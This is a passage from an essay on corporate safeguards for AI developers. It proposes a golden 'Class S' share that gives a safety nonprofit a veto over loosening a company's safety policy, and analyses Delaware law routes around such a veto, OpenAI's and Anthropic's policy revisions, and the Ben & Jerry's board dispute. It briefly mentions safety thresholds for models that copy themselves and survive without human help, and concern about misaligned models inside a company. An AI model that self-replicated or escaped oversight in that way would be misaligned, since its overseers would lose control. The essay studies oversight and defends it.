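The change to the release limit is a difficult case. Under the earlier framework, OpenAI would release only models that it rated medium risk or lower after applying safeguards (Fortune 2025). The new framework lets it release a model with High capabilities if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's old method was to repeat capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. It considered this method flawed and replaced it with a check of each safeguard. The new method could be better, but "sufficiently" leaves the company more discretion than a fixed rating did.

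If the nonprofit approved the competitor provision, the company could also argue that later reductions in safeguards needed no further consent, because each one would follow the policy. The nonprofit should approve such a provision only on condition that the company gets consent before each use.

The framework doesn't record who approved the 2025 revision, but it sets out a procedure for changes. The internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and recommends whether to adopt it. The chief executive or a designee then decides. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and can make decisions without the group's participation. The board may reverse a decision. The safety committee gained its contractual approval right only with the restructuring later that year.

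Critics focused on the competitor provision and persuasion. Fortune included Max Tegmark, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, among those who responded to the revision. thezvi cited an assessment by o3, one of OpenAI's own models, that described the company's argument on persuasion as "strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

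*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gave a more mixed verdict. It found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. A veto cannot fix this, since it can only preserve the level of assurance that the original text required.

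The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 is meant to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic completely rewrote its safety policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

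Anthropic still promised to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then require a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It would then have to match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction.

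Anthropic worried most about a situation between these two, a close race in which some developers are careless. The new policy contains no firm promise to pause in that case. Version 3.1 added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that its commitments did not cover.

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

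Under the sample clause, the company would have needed consent to make its pause conditional and to drop the lists of required controls for future models, which Anthropic had found "overly rigid". Paragraph 1(a) applies to each commitment separately, so the nonprofit could have refused these changes without blocking the improvements in the same document. Those improvements included risk reports every three to six months and external review of some reports. Williams and Freund saw value in the reports because Anthropic could use them to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high, even when it decides to proceed.

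The company might reply that the changes were a package and that it would not publish risk reports if it had to keep the old pause rule. The nonprofit would then have to decide whether the reports were worth giving up that rule. Without a veto, Anthropic's board could make that decision after consulting the Trust. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes for the board to approve, and version 3.4 kept this procedure.

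The new commitments depend on facts the company may not know. Anthropic conceded that it would often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applied, and would have to use its best judgment. If it overestimated its competitors, it could conclude that it had no significant lead and so no duty to delay. A nonprofit asked to approve the rewrite could have demanded that someone outside the company make that judgment.

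### The danger of freezing bad rules

The main objection to a veto is that early safety rules may be wrong, because developers wrote many of them before the dangerous models existed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered its 2023 framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. A veto that preserved outdated rules could make a company spend its safety budget on the wrong tests.

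Anthropic's log contains several examples. The company's first policy required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company replaced that threshold with a checkpoint for further testing, because it no longer thought the abilities originally described needed those safeguards. It also dropped a rule about how much computing to use when drawing out a model's abilities, since specific methods could become outdated. It even decided against having its own board approve tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often.

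Supporters of a veto can reply that it blocks only changes that loosen the policy. The security controls and monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 were stricter than before, so the sample clause would not have delayed them. Nor would it delay most updates to a policy that has fallen behind more capable models. If a company does need to loosen a rule, it can explain why and ask for consent.

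This reply works better for technical corrections than for Anthropic's argument about competitors. If a unilateral pause would make the world less safe, a nonprofit that refused to lift the pause rule would do harm. The nonprofit might also refuse too often, because it would take much of the blame if it approved a change that led to a disaster but would lose no revenue if it delayed a useful model.

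Still, every developer has a commercial reason to make the argument about competitors, so it seems better to require the company to persuade a body that does not profit from the answer. The nonprofit could also consent temporarily, until the competitor improved its safeguards. OpenAI's conditions for adjusting to a competitor would be a reasonable starting point for such an agreement, provided that the nonprofit, not the company, decided whether they were met.

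Keeping the schedule short is the best protection against freezing the policy. The schedule should cover results, such as keeping a model that could help build a biological weapon away from people who might misuse it, and leave test methods to the company's staff. If a safeguard is important enough to name, the schedule could let the company replace it with one that an independent tester finds at least as strong.

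A veto also gives the company a reason not to make new promises, since it might never be able to withdraw them. The nonprofit could reduce this problem by waiting a year before certifying a policy version with a new safeguard. During that year, the company could drop the safeguard if it proved useless. The nonprofit's previous certificate would remain in force, so the older commitments would stay protected.

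## Closing the routes around the veto

The sample clause stops the Class S company from loosening its safety policy, but the company might still eliminate the Class S share or move its models somewhere the share's veto doesn't apply. Delaware law offers several ways to do this, and most need only a board resolution and a majority of the common votes. Courts generally let a company choose the easiest one. Under the doctrine of independent legal significance, a transaction that complies with one section of the statute is valid even if another section would require an extra vote for the same result. The charter therefore has to block each route explicitly.

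### Amending the charter

Section 242(b)(2) of the Delaware Code, in *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, gives the nonprofit a separate vote on charter amendments that adversely change its class's "powers, preferences, or special rights". A charter cannot take this vote away.

The vote covers less than those words suggest. In 2022 Fox Corporation and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, amended their charters so that stockholders could no longer win damages from officers for careless decisions. Neither company gave its nonvoting stockholders a separate vote, and some of them sued, arguing that the ability to sue officers was one of their shares' "powers". Delaware's chief justice rejected the argument in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation* (Seitz 2024), because the class vote protects only the rights that define a particular class,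 and any stockholder can sue an officer.

Seitz relied on a 1942 decision about the W. S. Dickey Clay company, which had authorised more shares of a class that ranked ahead of its common stock for dividends. The common stockholders were worse off, but their shares carried the same rights as before, so they had no separate vote. The Court of Chancery reached the same result in *Orban v. Field* (1993), where new preferred stock diluted the common stockholders' voting power.

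The Class S board could therefore leave the veto alone and try to change something the veto depends on. If the schedule of protected commitments were in a different article from the Class S terms, the company could argue that shortening it changed only the company's obligations. The company could also create another class of stock with the power to order releases, and argue that this affected only the relative position of Class S. The charter should put the schedule inside the Class S terms and require Class S consent for any amendment that changes or conflicts with them.

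New shares of the same class are another danger, because a majority of the class decides how it votes. If the charter authorised a thousand Class S shares and the nonprofit owned only one, the board could issue the other 999 to an ally. The charter should authorise exactly one Class S share. The statute would then give the nonprofit a class vote on any increase in that number, as long as the charter did not waive that protection.

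### Merging the veto away

A company can also replace its charter by merging into another company. Section 251(c), in the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*, requires approval from a majority of the outstanding voting shares but gives no class a separate vote. The other company can be an empty shell that the board set up for the merger.

A merger can avoid a class vote on charter amendments, as the preferred stockholders of Warner Communications found in 1989. Time had bought about half of Warner's common stock and planned to merge a subsidiary into Warner, converting Warner's Series B preferred stock into Time preferred stock. Warner's charter required two-thirds of Series B to approve any charter amendment that harmed the series. Both sides agreed that the merger would harm it, but the Court of Chancery found that Series B had no vote because the harm came from the exchange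 of shares, not from an amendment to Warner's charter.

Avatex tried something similar in 1998. It was in poor financial shape, and its preferred stockholders claimed their shares represented all of its remaining value. On 13 April it created a subsidiary, Xetava, and the next day it announced it would merge into Xetava. The preferred stockholders would receive about 73% of Xetava's common stock and lose their special rights.

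One series of Avatex stock had better wording than Warner's. Two-thirds of its holders had to consent to any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal" of the charter, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Court of Chancery still followed the Warner decision, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed its ruling. *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (Veasey, 1998) explains that the merger amounted to a repeal because Avatex would cease to exist and its charter would become a legal nullity. The opinion also sets out the effects of different wording.

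| What the class may vote on | Does it vote on a merger? |
|---|---|
| "Amendment, alteration or repeal" of the charter | No |
| The same, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" | Yes, if the merger changes or removes charter terms and this harms the class |
| Any merger | Yes |

Veasey disapproved of the phrase "strict construction" to describe how courts read preferred stock, but he kept the rule that special rights must be clearly expressed. In *Benchmark v. Vague* (2002), the Court of Chancery described drafting guidance like Veasey's as a safe harbour rather than the only way to get the result. Other wording might therefore work, but a drafter has little reason to risk it.

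The middle wording applies only if the merger harms the class, which would be hard to show for a share that pays nothing. The charter should instead require consent for any merger of the company unless the surviving company's charter contains the same Class S share on the same terms. That would let the company make ordinary acquisitions without seeking consent.

A merger that only puts a new holding company above the existing company is less of a threat to the veto. Section 251(g) allows this without a stockholder vote, but the holding company must have the same charter and give stockholders an equivalent share for each one they held. If the operating company needed stockholder approval for an action before the merger, it must now get that approval from the holding company's stockholders.

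### Conversion, redemption and expiry

A term in the original charter can also end a veto. The gluten-free baker Mary's Gone Crackers had two series of preferred stock. Its charter required approval from a majority of Series B for twelve actions, including any that altered the series' rights "by merger, recapitalization or otherwise". But another clause converted all the preferred stock into common stock if 51% of the two series, counted together, voted for it. Series A was larger and had few special rights to lose.

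In February 2012 Mary's Gone Crackers sought votes to convert its preferred stock into common stock, but only from holders who had indicated their support. It did not ask Greenmont, an investor that owned more than seven million Series B shares. Once the company had 51%, the preferred stock was converted, and the board deleted its terms from the charter the same day. Greenmont sued and lost. Parsons (2012), in *Greenmont Capital Partners I, LP v. Mary's Gone Crackers, Inc*, held that the conversion did not alter Series B's rights, because the possibility of conversion had always been one of the terms. After the conversion, no Series B shares remained to vote on the charter amendment. Paul, Weiss' *Effectuation or Alteration?* (2012) concludes that courts generally judge each step separately, whatever the steps achieve together.

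The same reasoning probably applies to redemption, in which a company buys back its own shares. If the charter let the company redeem the Class S share for $100, the board could end the veto by paying that amount. Venture investors often negotiate redemption rights to protect themselves, according to Open Casebook's *Term Sheets*, but here the right would belong to the company. The share should not be redeemable or convertible without the nonprofit's written agreement, and it should not belong to a class whose other holders could outvote the nonprofit.

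A fixed expiry date weakens the veto holder as it approaches, as Ridley found at Jaguar. Tying expiry to an event can be worse if the company can cause that event. For example, a veto that ended when the company listed its shares would give the board an extra reason to list. If investors insist on an expiry clause, it should depend on something outside the company's control, such as a law that imposes equally strict safeguards.

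### Leaving Delaware

A Delaware company can convert into a company from another state. Section 266 requires a board resolution and approval by a majority of the outstanding voting shares, and the conversion may cancel existing shares or exchange them for cash.

The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, used this section to move to Nevada. Its charter required a two-thirds vote to amend or repeal certain provisions, and a stockholder argued that the move would amend or repeal them (Morris James, 2025). The founder controlled nearly half of the votes (Stark, 2024, *Delaware Court of Chancery Rejects the Application of a Supermajority Stockholder Charter*), and so would have needed few other votes for a simple majority but many more for two-thirds.

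The court ruled for the company in November 2024. A charter that requires a special vote for a conversion must do so explicitly, according to Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules No Supermajority for Nevada Reincorporation* (2024). The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supermajority Requirement Inapplicable in the Context of a Reincorporation to Nevada* recommends adding "conversion" to the Avatex phrase. For a company incorporated before August 2022, the statute treats a charter restriction on mergers as covering conversions too, but a newer company has to include the word "conversion" in its charter.

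The nonprofit should not expect a court to stop the move as unfair. McCarter & English's *Chancery Holds Proposed Conversion from Delaware Corporation to Nevada Corporation Requires Only* notes that in February 2024 the Court of Chancery applied a demanding fairness test to TripAdvisor's move to Nevada. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed a year later and applied a standard that defers to the board.

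### Moving the models and the staff

The company could keep the Class S share and its charter intact but move its AI models elsewhere. Section 271 of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires a majority vote of stockholders before a company sells all or substantially all of its assets. A developer that sold one advanced model and kept the rest of its business might not need any stockholder vote.

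A transfer to a wholly owned subsidiary also needs no vote unless the charter requires one. Potter Anderson's *Clarity or Confusion* explains that Section 271 has counted such a subsidiary's assets as the parent's since 2005. A later sale of those assets may therefore need a vote. But the board might instead give the subsidiary's shares to the common stockholders as a dividend, and they would then own the developer's business through a company with no Class S share. Section 271 mentions sales, leases and exchanges, so it may not apply to a dividend.

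The sample clause binds every entity the company controls, so it stops covering the subsidiary once the company gives up control. The charter should therefore restrict transfers of the models themselves. It could let the company transfer a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or give out a copy under licence, only if the recipient accepts the same veto.

No charter can stop employees from resigning, and a rival with enough computing power could hire the people who made a model and rebuild it. The charter can at least bar the company from helping the rival, for example by financing it or licensing code to it.

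### Insolvency

A company that runs out of money may have to hand its assets to lenders. Stream TV Networks, which was developing glasses-free 3D screens, had raised about $160 million from investors and lenders but had defaulted on its loans by February 2020. That May, a committee of outside directors agreed to transfer all of Stream's assets to SeeCubic, a new company set up by Stream's secured creditors, in return for cancelling the debt.

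Stream's charter required its Class B stockholders to approve any "sale, lease or other disposition" of substantially all its assets or intellectual property. The founding family, which owned most of the Class B stock, objected to a transfer of the company's assets. The Court of Chancery found that the board of an insolvent company could act without that approval. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in *Stream TV Networks, Inc. v. SeeCubic, Inc.* (Valihura, 2022), holding that the clause applied to the transfer. Hogan Lovells' *Stream TV Networks v. SeeCubic* stresses that the court read the clause by its own words and did not use section 271 as a guide.

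The same clause would probably fail in a charter written today. Under section 272, stockholders no longer have a statutory vote when a secured creditor seizes and sells its collateral, or when the board agrees to a substitute deal if the assets are worth no more than the debt. A charter clause that first took effect on or after 1 August 2023 does not cover these transfers unless it expressly says so.

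Even express wording might not stop a creditor from using its own legal right to seize collateral. The nonprofit is in a stronger position when the company first offers its models as security for a loan, because the statute lets a charter require stockholder consent at that stage.

### Wording that closes the routes

The Class S company could add two paragraphs to the sample clause.

> 6. Without the holder's prior written consent, neither the Corporation nor any entity it controls may, by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion, dissolution, dividend or otherwise:
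>
>    (a) change, conflict with or end the effect of the Class S terms, including the Schedule;
>
>    (b) issue another Class S share, or redeem, convert or cancel the existing one; or
>
>    (c) transfer, license or pledge the weights of a model covered by the Schedule, or control of an entity that holds them, unless the recipient is bound by the same terms.
>
> 7. The Corporation may not merge, convert, leave Delaware or dissolve without that consent, unless a successor's charter gives the holder the same rights. Paragraph 6(c) applies to transfers described in section 272(b) of the General Corporation Law.

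Paragraph 6(c) would cover a pledge to any bank that refused to accept the veto, so the company might pay more to borrow. Selling access to a model over the internet would not need consent, because customers do not receive the weights.

### Three attempts to escape

Suppose the Class S charter has only a weak clause that bars the company from loosening its safety policy without the nonprofit's consent. Four of the seven directors and the owners of 52 million of the 100 million common shares want to drop an expensive test, but the nonprofit refuses to consent.

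The board first proposes a charter amendment to delete the Class S share. The amendment has enough common votes, but the nonprofit's class vote defeats it.

The board then creates a shell whose charter has no Class S share. Under the merger agreement, each common share becomes one share in the shell, and the nonprofit gets $1 for its share. The same 52 million votes are enough to approve the merger. The company is the shell's only stockholder, so it controls the shell's vote. The merger removes the veto, and the new board can drop the test the same day.

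The company could also have transferred its assets. A sale of everything to a new company would have needed the same majority, while a transfer to a subsidiary would have needed only the four directors' approval. The weak clause binds only "the company", so the subsidiary could adopt its own policy.

| Attempt | Approvals needed with the weak clause | With paragraphs 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the charter to delete Class S | Board, 50,000,001 common votes and the nonprofit | The same |
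| Merge into a shell without Class S | Board and 50,000,001 common votes | The nonprofit too |
| Sell all assets to a new company not bound by the veto | Board and 50,000,001 common votes | The nonprofit too |
| Move the models to a wholly owned subsidiary | Board only | Board only, but the veto still applies to the subsidiary |

With the weak clause, the nonprofit could still sue the directors for breaching their duties by arranging the merger. But Veasey left such claims undecided in the Avatex case, so the nonprofit would rely on a judge's view of the directors' motives instead of a clear right to veto the merger.

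### An override on purpose

Investors may accept a strong veto only if there is some way to end it. They might worry that the nonprofit will become careless or hostile, run out of money, or keep defending a rule that everyone else considers obsolete. An override lets a large enough vote of stockholders end the veto or reverse a single refusal. Critics of Anthropic's Class T stock have long focused on its override, which founders and employees can apparently now use together.

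A charter cannot waive the class vote in section 242(b)(2), so the nonprofit could block a charter amendment that ended its veto. A stockholder override would therefore probably have to be a term of the Class S share itself, converting it into an ordinary share after a specified vote. The Greenmont decision suggests that using such a term would not count as altering the nonprofit's rights.

The strength of the veto then depends on how many votes the override needs and who can cast them. Suppose the founders own 30 million of the 100 million common shares, employees own 15 million, large funds own 35 million and small investors own 20 million. If the override needs 60% of all shares, no group can block it alone, and the founders and funds can pass it together. At 75%, the founders and the funds can each block it. At 90%, any of the four groups can block it alone.

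The charter must also state whether the percentage applies to all outstanding shares or only to the votes cast. If half of the small investors do not vote, 90% of the votes cast is 81 million, but 90% of all shares is still 90 million. Stockholders have sued over this distinction even in routine matters. In one case on the Delaware Courts website, a company planned to count only the votes cast on a proposal to authorise more shares, although its charter referred to all outstanding shares.

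Changing who can vote can matter more than raising the threshold. The founders may run the company and want the looser policy themselves, which is a reason to exclude their shares. But if only the funds and small investors could vote, a 75% threshold would require 41.25 million votes, and the funds already hold 35 million. A requirement for separate majorities of outside investors and employees would be harder to meet, though both groups could still gain financially from a faster release.

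Investors might later try to lower the threshold. In *Sellers v. Bancroft* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 1938), the plaintiffs challenged an amendment that cut a consent requirement for preferred stockholders from 75% to 60%. Under section 242(b)(4) today, if a charter requires a larger vote than the statute does, only that larger vote can change the requirement. Lowering an 85% override to 60% would therefore require at least 85% support. The nonprofit would probably also have a class vote, because a lower threshold would weaken its share.

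The best argument against an override is that stockholders would use it when the veto was costing them the most money, which might be exactly when the nonprofit was right to refuse. Most of the people a dangerous model could harm would have no vote. The nonprofit might also give in just because stockholders threatened an override.

But a veto that investors cannot lawfully remove is more likely to keep a bad rule in place for decades. It would also give them more reason to look for a gap in the wording, start again with a new company or lobby the legislature.

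A better exit would replace the nonprofit without ending the veto. If the nonprofit had stopped functioning or had acted in bad faith, the stockholders could ask an independent panel to transfer the share to another body with the same purpose. This would not help if the nonprofit was honestly defending a bad rule. If investors insisted on an override for that case, the charter could require approval by 85% of all outstanding shares in each of two votes a year apart, with the old policy in force until the second vote. Stockholders would be most tempted to use the override during a race to release a particular model, and the delay would make it useless for winning that race.

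## Choosing the holder and keeping it independent

Even if a charter closes every route around a veto, the holder can make the veto worthless by approving whatever the company asks for. A holder can also refuse sensible changes, or use its consent to promote an unrelated cause. The founders of the Class S company have to decide who would run the nonprofit, who could hold it to account and where its money would come from. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors have been fighting its owners since 2021, shows what can go wrong.

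### Five possible holders

| Holder | Whom it owes duties to | Who can sue it | Who chooses its members | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity (the OpenAI Foundation) | Its charitable mission | Mainly the attorney general | Usually the existing directors | Donors, an endowment or a stake in the company |
| Purpose trust (Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust) | The purposes in the trust agreement | Whoever the agreement names | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Anthropic covers its expenses |
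| Foundation without members (a Dutch stichting) | The purpose in its own charter | Depends on the country; Dutch courts can remove board members in limited circumstances | Usually the existing board | Often the company, through dividends or fees |
| Government (the United States at US Steel) | The public | People its decisions affect, if the law lets a court review them | Elected politicians | Taxpayers |
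| Employees as a class (Anthropic's Class E) | Normally nobody, when they vote their own shares | Normally nobody | The company, by hiring and dismissing | The company, through pay and stock |

A holder will probably take the most care not to upset whoever can sue it. An attorney general can act against a charity that neglects its mission, but these offices are often understaffed. At Anthropic, stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough can enforce the trust agreement, and they are more likely to complain about lost profit than about a weak safety test. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) add in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that the Trust's purposes include stockholders' financial interests, so its trustees could always choose to put profit first. A purpose trust holding the Class S share should have safety as its only purpose, and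 its enforcer should have no money in the company.

The holder's income can also change its incentives. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey and uses the company's profits to support a school. Fried and Reiter explain that the trustees get along with investors because their duty is to keep that money flowing to the school. A safety nonprofit that depended on an AI developer's dividends would have a similar reason to side with investors. The OpenAI Foundation is partly in this position, because it owns about a quarter of the company and its directors decide which causes receive the proceeds.

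A government has its own income and could call on its own security experts, but its priorities may change after an election. It may also want to use the share for other purposes, such as protecting jobs.

Employees know more than any outsider about how well the company runs its tests. But they usually own stock, and the company decides who belongs to the class. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Sam Altman returned. The company would also find it hard to show thousands of people confidential test results before a vote. Employees could more usefully elect one member of the nonprofit's board and have a protected way to report concerns to the board.

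A charity, or a purpose trust with an outside enforcer, therefore looks like the best holder for the Class S share.

### Steward ownership in the United States

A few American companies already give a foundation a share that carries only a veto. They are part of steward ownership, a movement to keep control of companies with people who work in them or are closely connected to them. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas 2022, Harvard Business Law Review) examines the first two companies to use this model, the clothing manufacturer Ziel and the online art seller Creative Action Network.

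Each company divides its stock into three classes. Insiders such as founders and employees hold the voting common stock. Outside investors hold preferred stock, which pays them but has no ordinary vote. A foundation holds the golden share, which lets it veto selling or liquidating the company, changing its public benefit, or giving votes to outsiders. The foundation cannot have economic beneficiaries, and the people who make its decisions cannot profit from them.

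Thomas finds that this model mainly reassures managers, because investors cannot replace them or force a sale. Many founders fear such pressure after what happened at the craft marketplace Etsy. In 2017, two years after Etsy listed its shares, its board dismissed the chief executive in response to investors' complaints about slow growth, and the company later disbanded the team that oversaw its social mission. The model may also reassure investors who care about the mission, since a founder who gives up the chance of a lucrative sale is probably sincere.

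Investors still have reasons to worry. They cannot vote out bad managers, who can raise their own pay instead of declaring dividends, and their returns may be limited. In one version, the company uses 30% of its after-tax earnings to buy back the preferred stock at five times its original price. If investors put in $1 million and the company earned $2 million a year after tax, it would pay them $600,000 a year and take more than eight years to pay the full $5 million. Ziel's founder reported that many investors were reluctant to accept the structure. An AI developer could hardly raise enough money this way, given that Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026.

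The model does not guarantee the social mission either, because the foundation has no say over everyday decisions. Thomas gives the example of a manufacturer that switches to cheaper, dirtier materials without selling the company or amending its charter. An AI developer could drop a safety test in the same way. Thomas proposes writing measurable social targets into the company's governing documents and giving investors more power if managers miss them.

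The Class S share would cover some of those everyday decisions. Common stockholders would still elect all seven directors, so investors would have less reason to fear entrenched managers but more reason to worry about the holder, whose veto would affect the company's main product.

The Purpose Foundation, the Swiss body that provides this veto service, has an easier job than a safety nonprofit would. Its charter requires it to veto any proposed sale and any change that would undermine the separation of votes from dividends. It therefore needs little technical judgment, and a company cannot easily talk it into an exception. A safety nonprofit could not work under such a rule, because it would sometimes have to approve a sensible loosening of the safety policy.

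### The board Ben & Jerry's got from Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and became known for their progressive politics. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to share power with an independent board.

Under the terms Fried and Reiter describe, Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably considered inconsistent with that integrity. Nine of its eleven members were independent directors who chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed.

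For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

### The 2021 decision and the lawsuits

An Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, had sold the ice cream since the late 1980s in Israel and in territory it occupied in 1967. In July 2020 the board told management to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements in that territory. Zinger kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law prevents companies from refusing customers based on their location.

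On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive had added a promise to stay in Israel through "a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to this and told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by handing over the business in Israel and the occupied territories, including rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. He no longer needed a licence and could go on selling there indefinitely.

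The board sued Unilever the following month, and they settled in December 2022. Unilever promised to buy from a Palestinian almond collective and to pay $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups. Anuradha Mittal, the board's chair, would choose the groups, but Unilever could reject her choices on reasonable grounds. Unilever rejected the groups she chose for 2023, and an arbitrator found this reasonable. After Unilever rejected her next choices, the board sued again in November 2024. The board also accused Unilever of blocking its public statements and threatening to dismantle it, which Unilever denied.

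In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year. Unilever said it did so because the trustees were resisting an audit.

### Magnum and the position in 2026

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served. This made Mittal and two others ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees.

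In early 2026 the former directors asked the court to let them challenge these changes. A federal judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit on 21 August (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*), but claims about payments and governance survived (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*).

The dispute has also become more personal. Cohen said in June that Magnum was destroying the brand's future by stopping it from criticising President Trump. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was still a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*, 2026). In September Magnum accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behaviour as chair (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

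The board was vulnerable because it sat inside the company. Its members were directors of Ben & Jerry's, so the owner could try to remove them by rewriting the bylaws. The staff they relied on reported to a chief executive whom the owner had chosen. The Class S nonprofit would be a separate organisation with its own rules and staff. Unilever also avoided the board's power over licences by transferring the business, and an AI developer might transfer its models in a similar way.

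### The case against self-appointed guardians

Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's to attack what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who can override investors for the sake of a mission but answer only to themselves. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can do too much as well as too little. Investors cannot remove them, and nobody can write a pay scheme that rewards benefiting humanity. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and the goodwill of its founders and staff.

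The paper calls the worst outcome "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also set back their own mission. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop sales of the ice cream in Israel but ended up with a licensee who could sell it there permanently. At OpenAI, directors tried to dismiss Altman at least partly over safety. The attempt failed, most of the directors lost their seats as a result, and several safety-minded researchers later left. The paper identifies only three companies that have combined investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. The third is Anthropic, which the paper considered less risky because of its stockholder override.

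Fried and Reiter don't expect many companies to copy the other two. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not adopt guardians at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. Fried also told Gioino that needing the agreement of a trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

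The evidence that guardians harm investors is weaker than the paper suggests. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the 2021 announcement. But Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and the news story they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices in its headline. The story they cite about the chief executive's departure links it to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and an activist investor's arrival. The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

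The evidence of harm to the mission is stronger, at least at Ben & Jerry's, because the directors plainly did not get what they wanted. It is harder to say what they should have done. *Social Mission Impossible*, a 2024 law review article, warns instead that a parent company with different motives can mistreat a subsidiary that has a social purpose. On that view, the board needed stronger rights. Both explanations may be partly true, since the directors started a fight they did not have the power to win.

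### Guardians as public policy

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss asks whether governments should encourage or require structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, or stop companies from dismantling them. His two conditions are that the structure leads a company to take safety and ethics more seriously than it otherwise would, and that the innovation society loses does not outweigh the protection it gains. He doubts that the best-known versions meet these conditions.

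Weiss worries mainly that guardians will do too little. A company may depend on an investor's money, a partner's computing power or a founder's knowledge, and any of them can pressure the guardians, even though the guardians have formal control. Guardians may give in if the company would otherwise fail. They also tend to know less about the product than insiders, so even sincere guardians can make poor decisions about safety.

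The OpenAI episode supports both this argument and Fried and Reiter's. The directors took a drastic step but lost because Microsoft and the employees had more practical power. Someone who thinks the directors did too much would give guardians less power, while someone who thinks the directors were too weak would give guardians more money, information and support among the staff.

Weiss's concern that limits on profit and unusual legal forms will drive away investors and talented staff doesn't apply to the Class S company, which is an ordinary corporation with no cap on returns. Fried and Reiter's point about competition does apply, because less careful companies can take up projects that a company with a Class S share abandons. A government could reduce that problem by requiring every leading developer to have a similar holder, but it would first need good evidence that such holders work.

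### A holder that can only refuse

OpenAI's directors failed in their attempt to dismiss the chief executive, a power the Class S nonprofit would not have. The episode is therefore poor evidence about how such a nonprofit would behave, though it does show how staff and investors might react to a decision they hated.

Ben & Jerry's is a closer comparison, because declining to renew a licence is a kind of refusal. That refusal was disruptive because Zinger would have had to stop selling when the licence expired. Refusing to loosen a safety policy, by contrast, normally leaves a company working under rules it already follows. To keep it that way, the Class S charter should never make existing products depend on regular new consents.

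A narrow mandate would also help. The Ben & Jerry's agreements listed eleven social priorities, such as sustainability and support for nonprofits, but let the company's objectives evolve in keeping with its historical mission. Fried and Reiter argue that the 2021 decision went beyond that mission, which the company's charter described as "nonpartisan", while the board believed it was doing its job. A short schedule of safety commitments leaves less room for such disputes.

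The schedule would not stop the nonprofit from selling its consent. The Ben & Jerry's board got almond purchases and donations when it settled its first lawsuit, and the nonprofit might ask for grants to causes its members liked. The nonprofit's charter should forbid it from asking for anything except safety measures in return for consent.

A refusal could still do harm, for example if it kept an old pause rule in force and the best researchers left for a less careful company. But a holder whose only power is to refuse seems more likely to refuse too rarely than too often, because consenting takes one signature and outsiders may never notice.

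### What the nonprofit needs to do its job

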